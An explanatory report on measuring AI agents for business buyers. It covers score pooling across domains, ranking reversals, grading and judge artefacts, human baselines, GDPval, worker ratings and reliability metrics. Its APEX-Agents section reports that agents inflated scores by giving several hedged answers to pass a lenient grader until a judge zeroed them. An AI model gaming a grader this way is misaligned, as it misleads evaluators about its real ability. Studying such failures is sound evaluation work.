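The prediction comes from the agent's results in other domains. σ is the standard error of the domain score, and τ is the typical distance between agents' true domain levels and the predictions. If agents specialise strongly, τ is large and the domain score gets more weight.

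The simplest version uses the agent's overall mean as the predicted score. That works badly when one domain is much harder than the others, because it would pull every customer support score up towards 80%. A better method predicts how an agent of that general ability would do in that domain.

A straight line fitted to the sixteen agents predicts 53.8% for Muse in customer support, based on its results elsewhere. Its measured score was 68.0%, with a standard error of 4.2 points. If τ is 4 points, then w = 16 / (16 + 17.4) = 0.48, and the pooled estimate is

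0.48 × 68.0 + 0.52 × 53.8 = 60.6

The same calculation gives 63.6% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 63.5% for Claude Opus 5, so Muse drops from first place to behind both. It would stay ahead only if w were above about 0.76. That is possible, because some of the 4.2-point error comes from the difficulty of the chosen tasks. That difficulty affects all the agents, so it matters less for their order, and leaving it out would reduce the error and increase w. The data are not enough to show whether Muse is the best agent for customer support, but 68% probably overestimates its level.

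The domain score gets much less weight in sales, where σ is 8.2 points and w is 0.19. If GPT-5.6 Sol were as far above average in sales as it is elsewhere, it would score 89%. Combining that prediction with its actual score of 100% gives a pooled estimate of 91%.

Pooling combines an agent's average with its domain score. As the number of tasks in the domain grows from very few to thousands, w rises from near 0 to near 1, and the estimate goes from depending almost entirely on the agent's general ability to depending mostly on its results in that domain. Because the prediction accounts for the domain's difficulty, the estimate for customer support stays low for every agent.

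Researchers already use this approach at several levels of a test. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) applies it to single test questions, pulling the estimates for questions with few attempts towards the mean of the rest. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) pools the parts within each domain but keeps the domains separate. It then weights each domain by how much a particular user will rely on it.

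In *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) pool results across domains by estimating each model's general ability together with its ability in each domain. They penalise domain abilities that differ from the general one without enough evidence. They applied the method to 4,272 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with between 91 and 1,534 questions in each of the 56 subjects they used. Scores in different subjects had a median correlation of 0.916, so a model's results in large subjects are very informative about its results in small ones.

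That correlation would probably be too high for a group of leading agents. The models Xie and colleagues used ranged from 1 billion to 238 billion parameters, and about 98% were community-made variants of a few model families. Pooling based on such a high correlation would make a real specialist look ordinary. A buyer should estimate τ from agents like the ones it is considering.

### Larger reversals across nine benchmarks

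In every CRM-Agent-Bench domain, the agent does similar work, talking to a user and updating records through the same scaffold. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) compared agents on more varied work, using 21,730 runs on nine benchmarks that covered web browsing, coding, scientific research and airline customer service.

Across the eight benchmarks with reported correlations, model rankings on any two had an average rank correlation of 0.46, well below the 0.79 Zhu found between benchmark scores. Rankings for repairing real software and for solving programming contest problems correlated at only 0.093, although both involve coding. Rankings on two tests of scientific programming correlated at 0.80.

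Some reversals are too large for small samples to explain. This table compares two models that use the same scaffold within each row. The standard errors assume that the scores are independent and that every task is pass or fail.

| Benchmark | Tasks | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (research questions) | 165 | 62.8% | 28.5% | +34.3 | 5.1 |
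| AssistantBench (web research) | 33 | 35.2% | 7.3% | +27.9 | 9.5 |
| USACO (programming contests) | 307 | 69.7% | 48.2% | +21.5 | 3.9 |
| ScienceAgentBench (data analysis) | 102 | 30.4% | 27.4% | +3.0 | 6.3 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 65 | 6.2% | 7.7% | −1.5 | 4.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini (software repair) | 50 | 46.0% | 54.0% | −8.0 | 10.0 |
| TAU-bench Airline (customer service) | 50 | 30.0% | 54.0% | −24.0 | 9.6 |
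| CORE-Bench Hard (reproducing research) | 45 | 26.7% | 51.1% | −24.4 | 10.0 |

GPT-5 had a clear lead on three of the eight benchmarks and Opus 4.1 on two. GPT-5's average over all eight was higher by less than four points, so a company choosing between them by average would have picked GPT-5. For airline customer service, that would have been the wrong choice, because Opus 4.1 scored 24 points higher there.

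These differences may have causes other than the model's ability. On AssistantBench, agents had instructions not to guess, and Opus 4.1 sometimes withheld an answer even after finding the information it needed. On GAIA, the older Claude Opus 4 scored 57.6% in the same scaffold, twice Opus 4.1's score, which suggests a problem with the setup. Kapoor and colleagues warn that when an agent hits a provider's usage limit and fails silently, the task is marked wrong. The programming contests and the two benchmarks that Opus 4.1 clearly won are therefore better evidence of a real reversal.

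The scaffold can also reverse the ranking of two models on a single benchmark. On a test of 300 live web tasks, GPT-5 beat Claude Sonnet 4 by 42.3% to 36.7% with the SeeAct scaffold, but Sonnet 4 won by 40.0% to 32.0% with Browser-Use. A company that can't change its scaffold should use the ranking for that scaffold, even if another ranking covers more tasks.

The study is good evidence that the best agent can change between very different kinds of work. But it can't show which agent is best for any of them now, because newer models have replaced those it tested and most of its results come from single runs.

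### When to follow the domain ranking

A domain ranking should override the overall one when the domain leader's advantage is too large to be luck. As a rough test, a lead should be more than twice the square root of the number of tasks on which the two agents got different results. Flash and Opus differed on 17% of tasks. At that rate, the lead needed would be:

| Tasks in the domain | Tasks with different results | Lead needed |
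|---|---|---|
| 555 | 95 | 20 tasks (3.6 points) |
| 125 | 21 | 10 tasks (8 points) |
| 18 | 3 | No possible lead is enough |

If two agents get different results on only three of 18 tasks, one can lead by at most three tasks, which is too few to pass the test. In a domain this small, the test can separate only agents with very different results. A buyer who picks the leader out of sixteen agents should require a larger lead than the test does, or confirm the result on new tasks, because the test assumes that the buyer chose both agents before seeing their scores.

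If a domain resembles the rest of the benchmark and its leader is only slightly ahead, the overall ranking is the better guide. If the work is very different, as programming contests are from airline customer service, τ is likely to be large and the domain's own results deserve more weight. Domain results that are too weak to justify buying an agent can still justify adding it to a shortlist. A company that handles only customer support should therefore include Muse in its trials, even though Muse is not among the top eight agents overall.

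When the leading agents' scores are too close to rank, buyers can choose by cost. At list prices, the first round of all 555 tasks cost $16.12 with Gemini 3.8 Flash and $191.00 with Claude Opus 5.

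## Are gaps between domains real or produced by the scoring?

To decide whether an agent is good enough for a job, a buyer has to know what a score means in that domain. In AlphaEval, the average agent scored 30 in human resources and 62 in technology research. Agents may really be much worse at recruitment, but such a gap can also appear when they are equally good at both jobs, because the domains may differ in how strictly the test grades, how many points a random answer gets, how well a skilled person could score, or how hard the chosen tasks are.

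### Grading rules

Suppose every task has five requirements, and an agent meets each one 90% of the time. With partial credit, it scores 90 on average. If a task counts only when the agent meets all five, and failures are independent, it scores 59 (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). The scoring rule alone makes a difference of 31 points, which is about as large as the gap between AlphaEval's best and worst domains.

Grading rules can also make a gap look smaller than it is. AlphaEval grades its core procurement tasks pass or fail, yet procurement has one of the highest mean scores. If it gave partial credit on those tasks, as it does on the finance reports, procurement's lead over human resources might be larger.

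### Chance and the human ceiling in résumé screening

AlphaEval grades résumé screening by F1, which combines precision and recall. In the sample task, the agent picks six of 24 applicants, and if the company's list also has six names, F1 is the number of matches divided by six. Random picks would match 6 × 6 / 24 = 1.5 names on average, for an expected F1 of 0.25, or 25 points. In procurement, a random selection from 2,000 electronic cards would almost never meet the requirements, so its expected score is near zero.

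If all 11 human resources tasks had this form, random picking would average 25, with a standard error of 4.7 points. The mean of 30 is only about one standard error higher, and two of the 14 model-scaffold pairs scored below 25. The best pair scored 38.9, while the best of 14 independent random pickers would score about 33 on average. All four pairs that used Claude Opus 4.6 scored above 32, so that model probably had some skill at these tasks.

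The other tasks may have a lower chance level. Lu and colleagues estimate that the 11 tasks represent 39 hours of professional work. If all that time went on screening, at their expert's rate of 20 résumés an hour, each task would involve about 71 résumés. Picking six of 71 at random would score about 8, so a mean of 30 would be more impressive.

A score of 100 may not be achievable either. Suppose ten of the 24 applicants are equally well qualified, and the company interviewed only six of them because it had six places. A perfect judge of résumés would pick six of the ten and match 3.6 of the company's six choices on average, for an average score of 60. The sample task's pass mark is also 60, so this judge would often fall below it and fail. Lu and colleagues give no score for a human recruiter, so nobody knows how close to 100 a good one would come.

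A simple formula adjusts for both problems:

rescaled score = (agent's score − chance score) / (human score − chance score)

It gives 0 for random answers and 1 for an agent that matches the human. With chance at 25, the result depends heavily on the missing human score:

| Assumed human score | Average pair (30.0) | Best pair (38.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7% | 19% |
| 60 | 14% | 40% |
| 45 | 25% | 70% |

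If chance were 8 and a recruiter scored 60, the average pair would be 42% of the way from chance to the recruiter's score. The published mean of 30 could therefore reflect almost no skill or a moderate amount. Asking a few recruiters to screen the same résumés would narrow this range at little cost.

### Difficulty within a domain

A domain's name is a poor guide to how hard its tasks are. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026), a benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis, uses tasks chosen to be at the limit of what current models can do. It covers 11 fields, including finance, law and chip design, and the best model scores 12%. The best finance score on AlphaEval was 70, from an older model. The 12% is for all 11 fields, not finance alone, but it shows how far testers can lower scores by choosing harder tasks. If a benchmark took its finance tasks from a set like this and its purchasing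 tasks from an ordinary office, agents would seem weak in finance.

In the one-ability equation used earlier, these effects mostly end up in a_d, the average agent's score in a domain. Comparing more agents can't separate them, because every agent does the same tasks under the same rules.

### The choice of judge

When a language model grades the work, the gaps also depend on which model does the grading. Bousetouane (2026), in *ProofAgent Harness*, a paper from the company that develops the test software of that name, scored agents in four domains. Three AI jurors discussed each agent's conversations and agreed on a score. Bousetouane compared jurors that ran on a large model with jurors that ran on Gemma 4B, a model small enough for a local computer. For agents based on GPT-5.5, the results were:

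| Domain | Large judge (Claude Opus 4.7) | Small judge (Gemma 4B) |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy and security | 8.4 | 8.6 |
| Medical triage | 7.8 | 7.4 |
| Code generation | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| Customer support | 6.6 | 9.0 |

Customer support was the weakest domain in the large judge's scores and the strongest in the small judge's. Two companies that each saw only one judge's scores would draw opposite conclusions if they saw different ones.

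The main comparison changed more than the judge, because the model that judged the test conversations also planned and ran them. The agent could therefore have faced different questions in the two columns. In an appendix example from customer support, both judges scored the same conversation but disagreed about whether one of the agent's replies had revealed protected billing information. The 2.4-point change in that example therefore comes from the scoring.

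The evidence is still thin, because the two scores for that single conversation equal the medians in the results table, so the customer-support result may rest on very few runs. In the other seven comparisons, including all four for agents based on Claude Opus 4.7, changing the model moved the score by 0.4 or less. Because the leniency affected one domain, it changed the gaps between domains, whereas equal leniency everywhere would have raised every domain's score by the same amount and left the gaps unchanged.

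AlphaEval checked its judge against experts on 20 tasks across six domains, or about three per domain. This sample is large enough to show reasonable agreement overall, but too small to show whether the judge is equally strict in finance and healthcare.

### Adding a human score

A study that Microsoft published in *Science* on October 22, 2026 shows how much a human score can change the reading of a result. Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. Microsoft AI gives these results in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026):

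| Cases | AI system | Physicians | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% | 47 points |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% | 33 points |

Judged by the AI scores alone, the two sets of cases seem about equally difficult. But the physicians scored 11 points lower on the very hard cases, even though they had reference materials for them, so the system's advantage was larger there. An AI that scored 50% on those cases would have beaten the physicians by 14 points, even though its score would make it look unfit for the work.

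The AI system more than doubled the physicians' score of 36%, so that score is a baseline rather than an upper limit. Specialists might have done better than generalists. A system can also beat a human baseline without being safe to use alone, and this one still got 17% to 20% of the cases wrong.

### GDPval: the same comparison in 44 occupations

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, compares AI output with a professional's work in every field it covers. Its 44 occupations are the mainly digital ones with the largest total wages within the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a report, spreadsheet or slide deck. The average task takes an expert about seven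 hours.

The published results cover 220 of these tasks, five for each occupation. The researchers collected three outputs per task from each model. Three professionals from the same occupation then compared each output with the human one, with both unlabelled. A comparison took over an hour on average. The blinding was imperfect, because some models have a recognisable style and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

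Each comparison ends in a win, a tie or a loss for the model. Epoch AI notes that the public leaderboard reports both the share of wins and the share of wins plus ties. If the model and the professional are equally good, and a share t of comparisons end in ties, then

wins = (1 − t) / 2

wins plus ties = (1 + t) / 2

If 10% of comparisons are ties, a model equal to the professionals would win 45% of the time and win or tie 55% of the time. Either figure means roughly the same thing in law as in retail, whereas an F1 score in one domain and a rubric score in another measure different things. Hard tasks are also hard for the professional, and a task that leaves room for taste doesn't cap the score the way a fixed list of names does. Gaps between domains can still arise because a model will win more often in occupations where the human examples are weaker.

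#### Results by field and file type

Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the seven models, winning or tying 47.6% of comparisons. Gaps between fields remained. The strongest models came close to the professionals in government, retail and wholesale trade, while in some other sectors every model had a low win rate. Results varied in the same way across individual occupations.

However, five tasks are too few to rank occupations. With nine comparisons per task, each model has 45 comparisons in an occupation. If all 45 were independent, a win rate near 50% would have a standard error of 7.5 points. If the nine comparisons on each task always agreed, the standard error would be 22 points. Even with the smaller error, the highest and lowest of 44 equally difficult occupations would typically differ by about 33 points by chance. The sector results are steadier because each combines about 25 tasks.

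Some of the differences between occupations may really be differences between file types. Claude did best on every type of deliverable except plain text, where GPT-5 led. Formatting was the most common reason experts rejected GPT-5's work, and more than half of its PDFs contained black squares in place of some characters. When the researchers told it to render its files as images and check them, the squares disappeared and its win rate rose by five points. A model that gets the content right but formats it badly could therefore score poorly in an occupation that mostly delivers slides. Patwardhan and colleagues warn that differences between file types may also reflect differences between occupations, because the occupations that deliver plain text differ from those that deliver other files.

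Win rates also fell steadily as tasks got longer, and were highest on tasks that take a professional under two hours. In a separate experiment, GPT-5 did worse when the researchers cut the instructions to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find data. A field with longer tasks or vaguer requests would therefore score lower even under blinded comparison.

#### What a loss means

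Work that loses to an expert with 14 years' experience can still be useful. When other experts reviewed a sample of GPT-5's losses, they rated about 29% as bad or catastrophic, including about 3% as catastrophic. In about 23% of ratings, they preferred the model's version, unlike the first grader. Most of the rest were acceptable but worse than the human work.

Disagreement between graders also limits how precisely the scale can measure. Two experts who judged the same output agreed 71% of the time, on a measure that gives half credit when one calls a tie. Guessing would give 50% if there were no ties and each side won half the time. OpenAI's automated grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time, but agreed less often on outputs from OpenAI's own stronger models.

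A field's win rate can decide whether using the model saves any time. On average, the professionals needed 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. Suppose a professional tries GPT-5 once and redoes the task whenever the output isn't better than human work. With GPT-5's win rate of 39%, the expected time is

4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes

where 4.5 minutes is the model's own working time. That saves 11%. The break-even point is a win rate of 28%, so with the same review times the model would save time in a field where it wins 40% of comparisons and waste time where it wins 20%. The calculation is somewhat harsh, since many of the losing outputs would need only edits, but it leaves out the cost of serious mistakes.

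#### Newer scores

Later models have passed the professionals overall. Arora (2025) reports that GPT-5.2 reached 70.9% on *GDPVAL*. Even if that figure includes ties, the model won more comparisons than it lost, unless more than 42% were ties.

More recent results are harder to compare with human work. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 led Artificial Analysis's version of GDPval with a rating of 1,890. The rating isn't a win rate over professionals, so it doesn't measure how far the model was above or below them. OpenAI reported no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, according to an October 2026 article in EconoTimes.

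Agents can compare less favourably against other human standards. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two at the top of its capabilities index.

### Workers' ratings of O\*NET tasks

GDPval measures whether AI work is as good as an expert's, but a company may care more about whether the work is usable. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research group MIT FutureTech, asked people with experience in each occupation whether AI outputs were usable. It collected 60,845 ratings of outputs from 41 models on 6,648 tasks in the O\*NET database.

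GPT-5 wrote a short, self-contained example of each task, and workers confirmed it was realistic and representative. Each worker then rated five outputs per example on a scale from 1 to 9, without being told that AI had written them. A 7 means a manager would accept the output as minimally sufficient without edits, an 8 means it is as good as an average worker's, and a 9 means it is better.

Overall, 60% of the outputs scored at least 7, 49.7% scored at least 8, and 27% scored 9. Moving the pass mark by two steps therefore changes the result by 33 points, with the same outputs and the same raters. The study kept one pass mark for all 22 job families, some of which are shown here:

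| Job family | Ratings | Usable without edits | Average task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 920 | 69.0% | 5.1 hours |
| Healthcare practitioners and technical | 5,235 | 64.9% | 3.8 hours |
| Office and administrative support | 5,680 | 63.9% | 3.2 hours |
| Management | 6,510 | 56.0% | 16.8 hours |
| Business and financial operations | 5,925 | 55.6% | 13.7 hours |
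| Computer and mathematical | 5,755 | 55.6% | 20.2 hours |
| Legal | 600 | 49.8% | 10.1 hours |

Repair work scores highest, at 69%, and law scores lowest, 19 points below it. The repair tasks exclude purely physical work, so the 69% doesn't mean that a language model can repair most machines. An earlier version of the study, with about 17,000 ratings, put the two extremes at 73% and 47%. The gap shrank from 26 points to 19 as the data grew, as usually happens when luck has exaggerated the extremes.

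Task length explains part of the remaining gap. Across the study, tasks that take ten times as long have a success rate about 6.6 points lower, or somewhat less after adjusting for differences between occupations, workers and models. The average computing task takes about five times as long as the average healthcare task, which would account for roughly three to five points of the nine-point gap between those fields.

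The domains share a scale only in that every worker answered the same question, and lawyers may be stricter than mechanics about what a manager would accept. The results also cover only language models answering written requests, without tools and in at most 700 words. Agents that work through files and databases might show different gaps.

*Working with AI* (2025) partly tests whether such gaps are real, because it applied the same measures of success to many work activities in conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot. The assistant did worse at data analysis and image generation than at other activities, and users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings showed the same pattern. Because these weaknesses appeared on two different measures, they are less likely to come from how either one was scored.

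### How much variation is left on a common scale

AlphaEval also takes its domains from O\*NET, so its results can be set beside the workers' ratings. Its six domains belong to only three of the job families:

| Job family | Workers' ratings | Mean scores of AlphaEval domains |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare practitioners and technical | 64.9% | Healthcare 38.6 |
| Business and financial operations | 55.6% | Procurement 61.7, finance 55.8, human resources 30.0 |
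| Computer and mathematical | 55.6% | Technology research 62.0, software 56.3 |

Healthcare is second to last in AlphaEval but has the highest rate of the three families in the workers' ratings. AlphaEval's healthcare tasks include calculating the dates of clinical trial visits, where one wrong number can make the rest wrong. The workers mostly rated shorter written answers. AlphaEval's low score is therefore better evidence about that kind of calculation than about healthcare as a whole.

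The spread is also much smaller in the workers' ratings, where the 22 job families have a standard deviation of 5.6 points, compared with 13.3 for AlphaEval's six domain means. Some of the 5.6 is sampling error, but removing it would leave about 4.5 points even if the five ratings of each example counted as only one. With a standard deviation of around 5, two job families picked at random would differ by about 6 points on average, compared with 15 for two AlphaEval domains.

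This comparison probably understates the real gaps. Job families are broad, and averaging over hundreds of tasks hides the ones that models do badly. Procurement and human resources both fall under business and financial operations, so a single figure of 55.6% can't show a difference between them. GDPval's sector results, which cover work with files, also suggest that some large gaps remain when models are compared with humans in every field.

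Mertens and colleagues also report that models improved by similar amounts in most job families, which fits the view that performance differs between fields but rises together. Some specialisation remains among the strongest models. Epoch AI now calculates its index separately for some fields, adjusting for how hard each benchmark is. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scored 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. Like the main index, these scores don't show whether Astra is good enough for either kind of work.

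On this evidence, a difference of 5 to 10 points between broad fields is plausible even with consistent scoring. A gap of 30 points is more likely to involve a particular kind of task or way of grading it. A recruitment firm that sees a score of 30 should find out what random picks and its own recruiters would score before it rejects the agent. A purchasing firm that sees a score of 83 should check whether its own orders are as hard as those in the test.

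## What an average success rate leaves out about dependability

Even a score for a single domain is an average over different tasks, and often over repeated attempts at each one. Suppose two agents both succeed on 80% of attempts at purchasing tasks. One is erratic, with an 80% chance of success on every task, while the other is steady, always succeeding on the same 80% of tasks and always failing on the rest.

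Repeating each task can distinguish a consistent agent from an inconsistent one with the same average success rate. Pass^k is the probability that an agent succeeds on all of k independent attempts at the same task, and pass@k is the probability that it succeeds at least once. Outcome consistency is the mean of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the agent's success rate on a task. It is 1 if the agent gets the same result every time it repeats a task, and 0 if it succeeds half the time on every task.

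| | Erratic agent | Steady agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 80% | 80% |
| Succeeds eight times out of eight (pass^8) | 0.8⁸ = 17% | 80% |
| Succeeds at least once in eight (pass@8) | Almost 100% | 80% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.36 | 1 |

A company can find out what the steady agent handles by testing it once on each task. If it always gets standard orders right and always fails when requirements conflict, the company can give it the standard orders and leave the rest to its buyers. The company can't pick out a safe set of orders for the erratic agent, because any of them may go wrong.

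This only works if the steady agent's failures follow a pattern that the company can recognise in advance.

The erratic agent is better when a program can check each result before it takes effect, because the company can let the agent try again. Allowing three attempts raises its success rate to 1 − 0.2³ = 99.2% but doesn't help the steady agent.

### Repeated attempts in banking, consulting and law

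Real agents fall between these two extremes. In January 2026, *APEX-Agents* gave eight agents eight attempts at each of its 480 tasks in banking, consulting and law. Professionals built 33 simulated projects with an average of 166 files each, then wrote tasks that took some searching, such as calculating a price-to-earnings ratio from a valuation model and a separate set of accounts. An attempt passed only if it met every criterion. The five best agents scored as follows:

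| Agent | Banking | Consulting | Law | All three | At least once in eight | Eight out of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 26.7% | 19.3% | 25.9% | 24.0% | 36.7% | 13.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.3% | 22.7% | 18.9% | 23.0% | 40.0% | 11.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21.6% | 13.2% | 20.2% | 18.4% | 34.0% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.8% | 12.4% | 23.9% | 18.4% | 37.3% | 6.5% |
| GPT-5 | 27.3% | 12.3% | 15.3% | 18.3% | 31.0% | 7.7% |

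The first four columns of scores are for a single attempt. The last two cover all three professions together.

In eight attempts at each task, Gemini 3 Flash always solved 13.4% of the tasks, never solved 63.3%, and sometimes solved the remaining 23.3%, on which it succeeded in about 45% of attempts. If it had instead had a 24% chance on every task, its average success rate would have been the same, but it would have solved 89% of the tasks at least once and almost none all eight times. It was therefore closer to an agent that solves the same tasks every time than to one with an equal chance on every task, although nearly half of its successes came from tasks that it also failed.

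The paper says that the agents' ranking does not change as the number of required successes grows, and takes this as a sign that they differ little in consistency. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 do swap places in its results, but their scores on a single attempt were only 0.1 points apart.

Scores have risen a lot since then. *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) describes a revised version from September with 80 tasks per profession. Claude Fable 5.1 had the best single-attempt score, 68.6%. GPT-6 Astra was the most consistent agent, succeeding on all four attempts at 56.3% of tasks, but it still failed at least once on about 44%. The *APEX newsletter* from Mercor, the company behind the benchmark, now lists Gemini 4 Argon at 82.4% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 75.5%.

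Top scores still differ by profession. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* gives 67.9% in law, 67.3% in consulting and 55.7% in banking. These figures come from a page that describes the original 480 tasks and ranks agents mainly by the share of criteria they meet, so they aren't directly comparable with the newer scores.

Some of the inconsistency came from how agents looked for information. In some tasks, a model searched the project's messages and found the company's preferred method in one run, but didn't look in another. *APEX-Agents* 1.1 also closed a loophole that had inflated agents' scores. The old grading only checked whether the right answer was present, so an agent could pass by giving several answers. Bennett and colleagues introduced an AI judge that gives such hedged answers a zero, which lowered some older models' scores by more than 20 points.

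*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) separates three possible causes of variation between runs: randomness in the model and its surroundings, ambiguous instructions, and changes of plan. A company can reduce the ambiguity by writing clearer instructions.

### Easy questions and their variants

A company rarely gives an agent exactly the same task twice. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Google, therefore tests models on close variants of a question as well as repeats of it. Its 544 questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, are easy for people. They form 136 families of four questions that require the same skill but differ in details such as names or layout. The models answered without tools, so the results apply to the model inside an agent rather than the whole agent.

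Each model answered every question six times. If c of n answers are right, the estimate of pass^k is the share of all possible sets of k answers that contain no mistake:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With five right answers out of six, pass^4 is 5/15, or 33%. The strictest score requires four right answers to each of the four questions in a family, 16 in all.

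| Model | One try | Same question, four out of four | Whole family, 16 out of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Average | 96.9% | 95.5% | 85.8% |

Most of the fall from about 97% to 86% comes from requiring success on four different questions. Repetition alone lowers the average by only 1.4 points. A model that always fails one of the four questions and always gets the other three right scores zero for the family, even though its behaviour is not erratic. Across all 18 models tested, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time.

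Even the steady agent may be hard to rely on for the tasks it handles, because it could fail close variants of them. In tests on families of four similar questions, failing one question only weakly predicted failing the others. When one of the top 12 models failed anywhere in a family, it usually had trouble with just one question and answered the other three correctly all six times. A company that tests one example of each kind of order could therefore miss a nearly identical order that its agent always gets wrong. Switching models may not help either, since 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant in one family of spatial reasoning questions.

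Models may do better than this on ordinary work, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed. Visual perception errors made up 73% of the wrong answers, so the results matter more for reading charts than for comparing prices in a spreadsheet. People given one try at the first question in each family got 90.8% right, which is lower than the leading models' single-try scores. The researchers didn't test people on repeats or variants, so there is no human score to compare with the 86%.

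### Four dimensions of reliability

Doing the same thing every time is only part of being dependable. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) looked at how aviation, nuclear power, car manufacturing and other industries judge critical systems, and found four recurring concerns. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML, they turn these concerns into 12 measures.

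| Dimension | Question | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way when it repeats a task? | Results, actions taken, and time and money used |
| Robustness | Does it still succeed when conditions change? | Accuracy after tool failures, changes of data format and reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Does its confidence show when it will fail? | Stated confidence compared with results |
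| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how badly? | Violations such as unauthorised changes or wrong refunds |

The consistency score averages three parts: outcome consistency, the similarity of the agent's actions, and the steadiness of its use of resources. The other main formulas are:

robustness = accuracy under changed conditions / normal accuracy (at most 1)

predictability = 1 − mean of (confidence − result)²

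safety = 1 − share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations

overall reliability = (consistency + robustness + predictability) / 3

Robustness is the average of this ratio across the three kinds of change. In the predictability formula, a result is 1 for success and 0 for failure. A violation has a severity of 0.25, 0.5 or 1.

Predictability combines calibration and discrimination, which the researchers also report separately. Calibration measures whether an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, and discrimination measures whether its successes tend to get higher confidence than its failures. Review rules based on confidence, like those in READY, need only discrimination.

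The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used the 165 research questions in GAIA and 26 airline customer-service tasks from TAU-bench, leaving out 24 that contained errors. Agents attempted each task five times under normal conditions. In further runs, the researchers paraphrased instructions, changed the format of details such as dates, and introduced faults in 20% of tool calls. Agents rated their confidence from 0 to 100 after finishing. GPT-4o, a language model, checked the records of each run for violations.

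Over those two years, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on TAU-bench and almost none on GAIA. Agents usually handled tool failures well, but some did much worse when a request was reworded. Newer models were better calibrated, but on GAIA their confidence was no better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to solve a task and doesn't always use the same one.

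### Is reliability independent of accuracy?

Rabanser and colleagues call all four dimensions "independent of raw capability". Their formulas don't fully support this. If m is an agent's average success rate, then

outcome consistency = (2m − 1)² + 4 × variance of success rates between tasks

Because the variance can't be negative, an agent that succeeds 95% of the time must have a consistency score of at least 0.81, while one that succeeds 50% of the time could score zero. Measuring with only five runs per task also tends to overstate consistency. The erratic agent's true score is 0.36, but five runs would give about 0.49 on average.

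The predictability score depends even more on accuracy. An agent that always states 80% confidence scores 0.84 if it succeeds 80% of the time and 0.54 if it succeeds 30% of the time, although in both cases its stated confidence gives no indication of which tasks it will fail.

The results show the same dependence. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online leaderboard, gives scores for all 15 agents, from which these correlations follow:

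| Score | Range across agents | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Predictability | 0.43–0.84 | 0.93 |
| Consistency | 0.69–0.84 | 0.54 |
| Robustness | 0.84–0.99 | 0.31 |
| Overall reliability | 0.69–0.87 | 0.92 |

An agent's accuracy therefore predicts its overall reliability score very well. This is compatible with the finding that reliability gained less than accuracy, because two scores can rise together at different rates. On the leaderboard, ten more points of accuracy go with about 0.026 more reliability. The size of that gain depends partly on the scale. Robustness makes up a third of the overall score, and it had little room to rise because every agent scored at least 0.84 on it.

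A later paper, *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), also found that more accurate agents were more consistent, though it tested only five. It ran each agent repeatedly on an updated version of CORE-Bench, the test of reproducing published research. *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (2026) cites an earlier study with the same finding. The paper itself measures whether an agent keeps to a coherent strategy across different tasks, and this kind of consistency doesn't rise and fall with accuracy.

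Rabanser and colleagues reply that measuring reliability separately becomes redundant only when accuracy is perfect. Below that level, two agents with the same accuracy can fail in different ways, as the erratic and steady agents do. In *New Paper*, an article about the study, they consider whether users might tolerate unpredictable errors from an agent that is 99% accurate. They think high-stakes work without human review would need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy.

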